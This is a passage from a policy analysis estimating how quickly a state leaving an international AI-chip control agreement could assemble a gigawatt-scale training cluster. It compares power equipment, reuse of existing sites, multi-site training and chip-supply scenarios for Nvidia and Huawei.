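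A site with a gigawatt of IT power might need around ten large transformers. That is a small order relative to national output, so giving it priority could plausibly cut the wait from years to months. The transformers must match the local voltage, but a government could choose a site to suit the ones it can get. It could also take spares from utilities and accept that the next failure elsewhere would cause a longer blackout.

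Priority orders have no force abroad, and the United States imports most of its large transformers. The orders also stop helping as a program grows. The Energy Department's plan for another former enrichment plant, at Portsmouth, Ohio, includes 10 GW of data centers and 9.2 GW of gas power, according to Rigzone. That much gas power equals about nine months of GE Vernova's recent turbine shipments, and diverting those turbines would delay many other power plants.

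Raising output takes longer than changing who gets it. In June 2022 President Biden invoked a different part of the act to support new transformer production, but Congress provided little money, and the long waits continued.

A government can hire workers away from other projects or assign military engineers, but it can't quickly train more. It could also shorten testing by accepting more breakdowns. This would save little time, since testing takes only weeks, and the extra repairs might take longer than the time saved.

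### Buildings that already have power

The fastest way to get a grid connection is to take over an existing one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. This is probably an undercount, because it misses Chinese sites and many that companies run for themselves. A country with a tenth of them would have roughly 34 to 133, with a combined capacity of at least 0.3 to 1.3 GW.

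The estimate doesn't show how many could hold AI chips. The electrical supply is usually reusable, since 10 MW can feed a thousand ordinary racks or a hundred dense ones. But most ordinary halls have only air cooling, which usually can't be reused. The owner would have to add pipes, pumps and heavier power cables, and most of the floor would be empty.

A state with older chips could avoid most of this work. A server with eight H100s uses about 10 kW and can be air-cooled, so an ordinary rack could hold one. The cluster would need more space and longer network cables, but not a new cooling system.

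Cryptocurrency mines offer larger blocks of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest has up to 500 MW. The mines' buildings are less useful than their substations because many are sheds with large fans, little backup power and slow network connections.

Aluminum smelters are larger still. Smelting a tonne takes about 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a plant that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws:

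500,000 × 14 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 800 MW

China makes about 44 million tonnes of aluminum a year, which takes around 70 GW. Closing smelters with 2 percent of that output would free 1.4 GW, enough to run a data center with a gigawatt of IT load. The few smelters left in the United States draw about a gigawatt in total. A smelter does not have the right cooling for chips. The metal in its pots can also freeze solid if the power is off for more than a few hours, so a government that took the power for a cluster might lose the smelter for a long time.

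Converting a site with a good power supply would probably take six to 12 months. Most of that is the wait for chillers, followed by installation and tests. The bitcoin miner Core Scientific planned for about a year when it agreed in June 2024 to convert roughly 200 MW for CoreWeave, a cloud company. xAI was faster at its Memphis factory, partly because it rented cooling equipment.

An existing grid connection doesn't guarantee a fast project. Paducah already has transmission lines, water and fiber from its years as an enrichment plant, but its developers also want to build 2 GW of new gas generation. The old plant also left contamination, and WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026) reports that the cleanup will last until 2065 and cost about $17 billion. At Lordstown, Ohio, Epoch AI expects a data center of at most 0.3 GW to use an existing factory's substation,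 which may let it avoid much of the wait for a connection.

For a state leaving multi-party control, the most useful buildings may be the ones that hold its locked chips, because they already have power, liquid cooling and a fast network. If the state had enough ungoverned chips, it could replace the locked racks within weeks, although newer racks might need different pipes or cables. Inspectors at the site would notice at once, but other governments would lose the warning time that new construction would have given them. An agreement that locks the chips but leaves the state in control of the buildings therefore depends almost entirely on control of the chip supply.

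### One training run at several sites

A state that takes over existing buildings will probably end up with several medium-sized sites instead of one large one. That is fine for running finished models, but training is harder to split across sites. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that developers still trained the largest models mainly within single data centers.

In the simplest method, every site keeps a full copy of the model and works on different data. After each step the sites combine their corrections to the model. With N sites, a correction of size G and a connection of speed B at each site, a standard way of doing this takes:

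exchange time = 2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × G ÷ B

A model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, has a correction of 16 terabits. If the arithmetic for one step takes 20 seconds and the sites wait for each exchange to finish, the cost is:

| Sites | Connection at each site | Exchange time per step | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 terabit per second | 16 seconds | 80% |
| 2 | 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 8% |
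| 10 | 1 terabit per second | 28.8 seconds | 144% |
| 10 | 10 terabits per second | 2.9 seconds | 14% |

The model size and step time are invented, but they show that the connection between sites matters more than the number of sites. Distance matters little, since a signal crosses 1,000 km of fiber in about five milliseconds. A single pair of modern optical fibers can carry more than 10 terabits per second, and a government could take over fibers that telephone companies already own.

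Better software makes it easier still to split training across sites. Sites can exchange corrections while they keep calculating, or exchange them less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023 that small language models trained well when their copies synchronized once every several hundred steps, though this may work less well for the largest models. Google also trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers that year. Much of today's training consists of models attempting problems and having their answers scored, which separate sites can do with little communication.

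Splitting a run across sites therefore seems feasible, with a loss of 10 or 20 percent, at least for a state with good engineers and good fiber. More sites also mean more breakdowns, and one failed site can hold up all the others. But if five existing 200 MW sites were ready a year before a new gigawatt site, most governments in a hurry would accept the loss.

### What crash programs have achieved

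Supporters of fast construction often mention the Manhattan Project. Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, quotes an Energy Department official who called the current effort "Manhattan Project 2.0." Oak Ridge is the best part of the original Manhattan Project to compare with a data center, because it used an enormous amount of electricity and was built on former farmland.

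| Oak Ridge plant | Work began | First operation | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, which separated uranium with magnets | February 1943 | November 1943, then January 1944 after repairs | 9–11 |
| Power station of about 238 MW | June 1943 | Spring 1944 | About 10 |
| K-25, which separated uranium as a gas | Autumn 1943 | January 1945 | About 15 |
| S-50, which used heat from the power station | July 1944 | September 1944 | 2 |

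The government used most of the powers described above. It took the land, gave the project the highest priority for materials, and lent it more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury when copper for the magnets was scarce. The workforce reached about 80,000. Demand for electricity peaked at around 300 MW in September 1945, and existing dams met some of it.

That is a small site by today's standards. In peacetime, xAI reached 278 MW of IT power at Colossus 1 in ten months. But xAI could buy finished chips and generators, while Oak Ridge's engineers were still inventing some of their equipment during construction.

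The power station was generating electricity about nine months before K-25 could start, because engineers had trouble producing the fine metal barriers that separated the uranium. S-50 went up so quickly partly because it could use steam that K-25 did not need yet. Specialized equipment determined when K-25 could start, much as chips might determine when a cluster could start in a state that has to make its own.

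The next round of enrichment plants is closer in size to a modern AI site. In October 1952 a group of utilities agreed to supply the new plant at Portsmouth, and built two coal-fired power stations with a combined capacity of more than 2 GW. Both were operating in 1955, less than three years after the agreement. At Paducah the developers need until 2031 or 2032 to build 2 GW of gas power and the data centers it will serve. In the 1950s power equipment was easier to buy and environmental rules were far weaker. A government could decide to weaken the rules again, but it could not make equipment easier to buy just by deciding to.

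### Governments that slow construction down

Governments also stop data centers. Texas, the state with some of the fastest large projects, froze new permits in August 2026 after requests to connect to its grid grew to hundreds of gigawatts. Such a freeze mainly hurts projects that have not yet applied, including any cluster a government has only just decided to build.

Local bans are spreading as well. Epoch AI reports that Lordstown has banned future data centers and that residents oppose the Stargate site in Michigan. The two counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year bans, according to Pounds, though the bans do not apply inside the city.

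A national government can overrule a county more easily than it can avoid delays caused by its own changes of plan. Oak Ridge was one of four sites the Department of Energy picked for AI data centers in 2025. The department received proposals for the site by a December deadline, then turned them all down for the time being to concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky. The companies that wrote them lost at least eight months.

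A state that leaves an international agreement has to expect resistance from abroad too. Keeping the project secret would probably slow construction. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found such a slowdown for one kind of hidden site.

Sanctions can delay a power project more than permitting can. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, its government wanted two gas-fired power stations there with a combined capacity of about 940 MW. Sanctions barred Western companies from supplying them. Russia eventually installed turbines that Siemens had sold for use elsewhere in the country, and the stations reached full operation in March 2019, more than a year behind the original plan. They took about four years to build, even though the Russian government had full control of the land, the permits and the courts.

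## Which limit binds first, from four starting points

Whether power or chips arrive last may depend on how much compute a buyer wants, according to an Epoch AI analysis written when Colossus 1 was the largest AI supercomputer Epoch knew of. Epoch estimated lead times (from planning an AI model to deploying it) for companies that invest different amounts in compute.

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
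|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center and a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Greatly expand an existing chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

### Why lead times grow with size

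A company that needs a thousand chips for a few weeks can reserve them from a cloud provider a few days ahead. Companies that need tens of thousands usually buy their own and wait tens of weeks for delivery. Meta, for example, waited six months for 10,000 Nvidia A100s. Hundreds of thousands of chips often need a new building, and a million or more can need over a gigawatt of power.

Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI chose the low end of that range because it expected AI companies' demand to overcome some of the usual delays. At larger scales, chip factories run short of capacity. ASML, the main supplier of their most advanced equipment, delivers 12 to 18 months after an order, so expanding a factory takes about two years, including installation. A new factory takes around three years to build, plus time for permits.

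Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to construction time. Sites built since that estimate roughly fit it. Colossus 2 had 11 times as much compute as the first stage of Colossus 1 and took 11 months longer to reach that level. Abilene took 13 months to grow from about 130,000 H100 equivalents to an estimated one million. Epoch AI's article is less consistent about the margin of error, first giving eight months as a plausible increase and later four.

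The two-to-three-year row now looks slow for the fastest builders. Colossus 2 cost an estimated $35.8 billion and reached 946 MW of IT power in 15.5 months, counting from land clearing and excluding planning. Epoch AI had expected Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana in late 2029 or 2030. In its November 2026 ranking, it projects 1,632 MW of IT power there in 2028, but many of its other projections have slipped.

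But chips have become harder to get. The main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025 was in packaging, the step that joins processors to memory, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* argues that the largest cloud companies would now spend more if factories could make enough processors and memory. Epoch AI's table gives one company's investment, but all the companies share the same few factories, so supply can run short well before any one buyer spends $300 billion.

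The table also assumes that the buyer can order from Nvidia. A state that has lost access to foreign chips may need more factory capacity even for its first large cluster, which would put it in the last two rows however little it plans to spend.

### One target and the assumptions behind it

The schedules below use the same target, the 1,112,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 had on June 15, 2026, 472 days after land clearing began. If chips arrive at a steady rate, the rule for usable compute becomes:

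time until the cluster can run = the longer of T and (N − S) ÷ R

N is the number of H100e the state wants, and T is the time it needs to build and power the site. S is the number of ungoverned H100e the state already has, and R is the number it receives each year.

The calculations assume that:

- the state starts building and collecting chips on the same day, with no chips in hand unless the text gives a number;
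- the site takes 472 days, whoever builds it and whichever chips go into it;
- chip production continues at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026;
- chips reach the site as soon as the factory finishes them;
- all the chips are free of locks and can work together as one cluster;
- an H100e does the same amount of useful work whichever company made it.

Most of these assumptions overstate how fast the state would build. The 472 days depended on an existing warehouse, rented turbines and a regulator that did not require permits for the turbines. The assumption of steady chip production could be wrong in either direction.

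The two limits take equally long when R is N ÷ T:

1,112,000 H100e ÷ 472 days ≈ 2,360 a day, or 860,000 a year

The state has its chips before the site is ready if its chip supply is larger than that, and after if the supply is smaller.

### A state that can direct Nvidia's supply

Nvidia's estimated output for 2026 is 23 million H100e, or about 63,000 a day, so producing the whole target would take about 18 days. The site would be ready more than 14 months later. Even if delivery took another half year, the chips would arrive about nine months before the site was ready, so the facility is the binding limit.

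Construction time replaces chip supply as the limit at 860,000 H100e a year, which is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. A state that could buy or divert 4 percent of that output would still have to wait for its data center to be built.

The United States is the obvious example, but it doesn't control the whole supply chain. TSMC makes the processors, mostly in Taiwan, and two of the three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are South Korean. If those governments belonged to the arrangement, they could cut off future production. They would have to act quickly, though, because the target needs so little of a year's output that chips already finished or on their way to customers might be enough.

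### China with Huawei's chips

If the Chinese government took everything Huawei made at its 2026 rate, it would need:

1,112,000 ÷ 880,000 ≈ 1.26 years, or about 461 days

That is just over 15 months, 11 days less than the construction time. The uncertainty in either number is far larger than 11 days, so this is effectively a tie.

Small changes can break the tie. If the government also took the chips of Huawei's Chinese competitors, it would receive about 1.1 million H100e a year and have enough in 12 months, before the site was finished. The site would also be finished after the chips arrived if construction took longer because Huawei's chips use more power. At the power-to-compute ratio Epoch AI estimates for Horinger, the cluster needs about 2.3 GW of IT power, two and a half times what Colossus 2 had. China could keep to 472 days by building two or three sites at once, but a single site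 that grew at Colossus 2's pace would take around two and a half years.

The calculation also relies on a stockpile of foreign HBM that is running out. With Chinese-made HBM alone, Huawei would produce 230,000 H100e a year by Epoch AI's rough estimate of 1 percent of Nvidia's output, and reaching the target would take nearly five years. Epoch AI's more detailed estimate for 2026 is only about 120,000 H100e, and at that rate it would take more than nine years.

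Those waits are too long to use as forecasts, because they assume that Chinese memory production never grows. Epoch AI expects it to support about a million H100e a year by 2028. Steady growth between the two estimates would give around 350,000 in 2027. A state that started collecting chips in January 2027 would then have:

350,000 in 2027 + 762,000 in the first nine months of 2028 = 1,112,000

The chips would take about 21 months, or slightly longer if most of 2028's output came late in the year. They would still arrive after the building was finished, but about six months later instead of more than three years later.

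Huawei could close even that gap if it kept making its 950PR chips, which don't use HBM, at the 2026 rate of 375,000 H100e a year. The total would then reach the target after a little over 15 months, another tie. Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't include more chips of this kind, but Epoch AI notes that a severe enough memory shortage could change them. The 950PR's slower memory could also make this cluster less useful than one with the same H100e count but faster memory.

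### A state with power but no source of chips

If a state has no chips and no supplier, S and R are both zero, so the formula gives no date until the state finds a source of chips.

The state can still build while it looks for a chip seller. If a seller needs six months to deliver, the state has about nine months after groundbreaking to find one without delaying the cluster. Each additional month of searching delays the cluster by a month.

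Smuggling alone would take far too long for a cluster of this size. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite export controls. At 100,000 H100e a year, reaching the target would take 11 years. It could take longer because an A100 counts for much less than one H100e, and a smaller country might not have China's smuggling networks.

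A single decision by a friendly government to export chips could make construction, rather than chip supply, the limit that binds first. McGuire estimates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Because an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, steady deliveries at that rate would meet the target in about four and a half months, before the building was ready.

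### A state that already holds chips

If a state has more than a million ungoverned H100e and a site with enough power, only fit-out and testing remain. Judging by xAI's record, the first 139 MW of IT power would take about four months. Adding the other 807 MW at Colossus 2's fastest pace would take 18 weeks, for a total of about eight months.

Installation might go faster if crews worked on every hall at once. Epoch AI allows three months to install AI servers in one structurally complete building at Horinger. In fully equipped halls, the first chips could be training within weeks.

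Few governments could gather this many chips. Five American cloud companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and Google alone has the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI puts worldwide sales through 2025 at 20.2 million H100e, so the Chinese share is:

5% × 20.2 million ≈ 1 million H100e

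That is nearly enough to match Colossus 2 in June 2026. But the chips are spread among many companies that use them for their products, and they are a mix of Nvidia and Huawei designs. A government would struggle to combine them all in one training run, though it could more easily use them to run finished models.

It may not need them all, either. If China took over half of its existing stock and all of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate, it would need another 612,000 H100e, which is a little over eight months of production. The site would then be the binding limit by a wide margin.

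An arrangement that puts locks only on new chips would not cover existing ones. The most detailed proposal relies on a second processor in each chip, and the chips already in Chinese data centers don't have one. The parties would have to collect those chips, monitor them in some other way, or wait for them to become obsolete. Otherwise a state could have a large reserve of ungoverned compute on the day it signed.

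### The same schedules for 100,000 H100e

A smaller cluster changes most of the results. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e after 131 days, so the limit that binds first now changes at a supply of about 280,000 H100e a year.

Nvidia makes 100,000 H100e in less than two days and Huawei makes them in about six weeks, so the facility is the limit in both cases. With Chinese-made HBM alone, the chips would take five months at 230,000 H100e a year or ten months at 120,000. Both are longer than xAI needed for its facility but shorter than the 16 months Abilene took to open its first building of roughly this size, so chips would probably not be the limit for a builder starting from bare ground.

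The state with power but no chip supplier has no firm date. But smuggling on the scale of the 2024 estimate could supply the cluster in a year or more, so it is a serious route for a cluster of this size. The state that already holds chips would need about four months to fit out its halls, or a few weeks if they were finished.

A cluster's size affects which limit comes first, as Epoch AI argues, but the size at which that limit changes depends on the chip supplier. A state supplied by Nvidia could build far beyond a gigawatt before it ran short of chips, while a state that built as quickly as xAI but had only Chinese-made HBM could run short at 100,000 H100e.

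### Which assumption matters most

The table shows how long each cluster takes to be ready to run and which input arrives last. The final two columns are for the earlier target of 1,112,000 H100e.

| Starting point | 1,112,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e | Half the chips go to other users | Construction takes three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's supply | 15.5 months: site | 4 months: site | 15.5 months: site | 3 years: site |
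| All of Huawei's output | 15.5 months: tie | 4 months: site | 2.5 years: chips | 3 years: site |
| Chinese-made HBM only, no growth | 4.8 years: chips | 5 months: chips | 9.7 years: chips | 4.8 years: chips |
| Power but no supplier | No date: chips | No date: chips | No date: chips | No date: chips |
| Chips in hand and a powered site | 8 months: fit-out | 4 months: fit-out | Half the cluster in 6 months; no date for the rest | 8 months: fit-out |

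Sharing the chips makes almost no difference to a state with Nvidia's supply, which would need 35 days of output instead of 18. It is realistic to assume the state could take about half of the output, since Epoch AI reports that Nvidia's four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. A government could let Nvidia keep filling those customers' orders and take the chips it needed from everyone else's.

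For China the same change adds more than a year, because Huawei's output only just met the target before it. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are also waiting for Huawei's chips, so the government would have to choose between supplying them and supplying its own cluster. In an emergency it might well choose the cluster, but those companies would then fall behind.

Three years is a reasonable test of slower construction, because Epoch AI projects that the current Stargate sites will take about that long to build in full. At that pace, Huawei's chips would be ready before the building, even if half of them went elsewhere. The same is true of chips that use only Chinese-made HBM, if production grows as Epoch AI expects. So if a state can't build as fast as xAI, China's chip shortage matters less, at least for a single cluster.

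The answer depends most on how many ungoverned chips the state can get. Increasing construction time from 472 days to three years makes it 2.3 times as long. Cutting the chip supply from Nvidia's output to 1 percent of it makes the wait for chips 100 times as long, from 18 days to nearly five years. A state with no supplier would wait indefinitely, and one with a large stockpile can skip the wait.

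Errors in the H100e count matter less, but they could still decide which limit binds when the timelines are close. If weaker software made Huawei's chips do a third less useful work than their rating, the government would need 50% more of them. If it took all of Huawei's output, the wait would rise from 15 months to 23, and chips would clearly be the last to arrive.

### A record that keeps moving

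All these schedules aim for a fixed amount of compute, but a government may care more about how its cluster compares with the largest one elsewhere. If that record doubles every seven months, then over 472 days it grows by:

2^(15.5 ÷ 7) ≈ 4.6

A copy of Colossus 2 would therefore open with about a fifth of the new record holder's compute. For the state that already has its chips and finishes in eight months, the share would be about 45 percent. If construction took three years, it would be 3 percent.

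These shares depend heavily on the growth rate. Epoch AI's central estimate is that the record grew 3.3-fold a year, but simulations that allowed for errors in the data gave rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. The copy would open with about a third of the record at the slowest of these rates and about an eighth at the fastest. The earlier *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. At that rate, the copy would open with 30 percent of the record.

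Known construction plans suggest that the copy would at first compare better than the trend implies. If a government had broken ground on June 15, 2026, it would finish the copy on September 30, 2027, when the trend puts the record at about 5.2 million H100e. But in June 2026 Epoch AI expected no site to have much more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and it later projected that Colossus 2 would have 1,824,000 H100e. The copy would have about 60 percent as much.

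The advantage might not last long. In June, Epoch AI projected that a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, would reach 3.5 million H100e by mid-November 2027, which would cut the copy's share to less than a third within seven weeks. If Cedar Rapids were delayed by several months, as other sites have been, the copy would stay competitive for longer.

In any case, a training run may need more computing power than the copy could offer. In late 2025 Epoch AI estimated that, if the trend continued, the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e, more than twice what the copy would have. The copy could do the same total work by running for more than twice as long, but that would add months to the schedule, which so far ends when the chips switch on.

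A government that insisted on matching the record would have to build a bigger site from the start. On the seven-month trend, the site would need about 5.2 million H100e by day 472. Nvidia makes that many in 82 days, so power and construction would still determine the date. Huawei would need almost six years at its 2026 rate, and the record would keep growing in the meantime.
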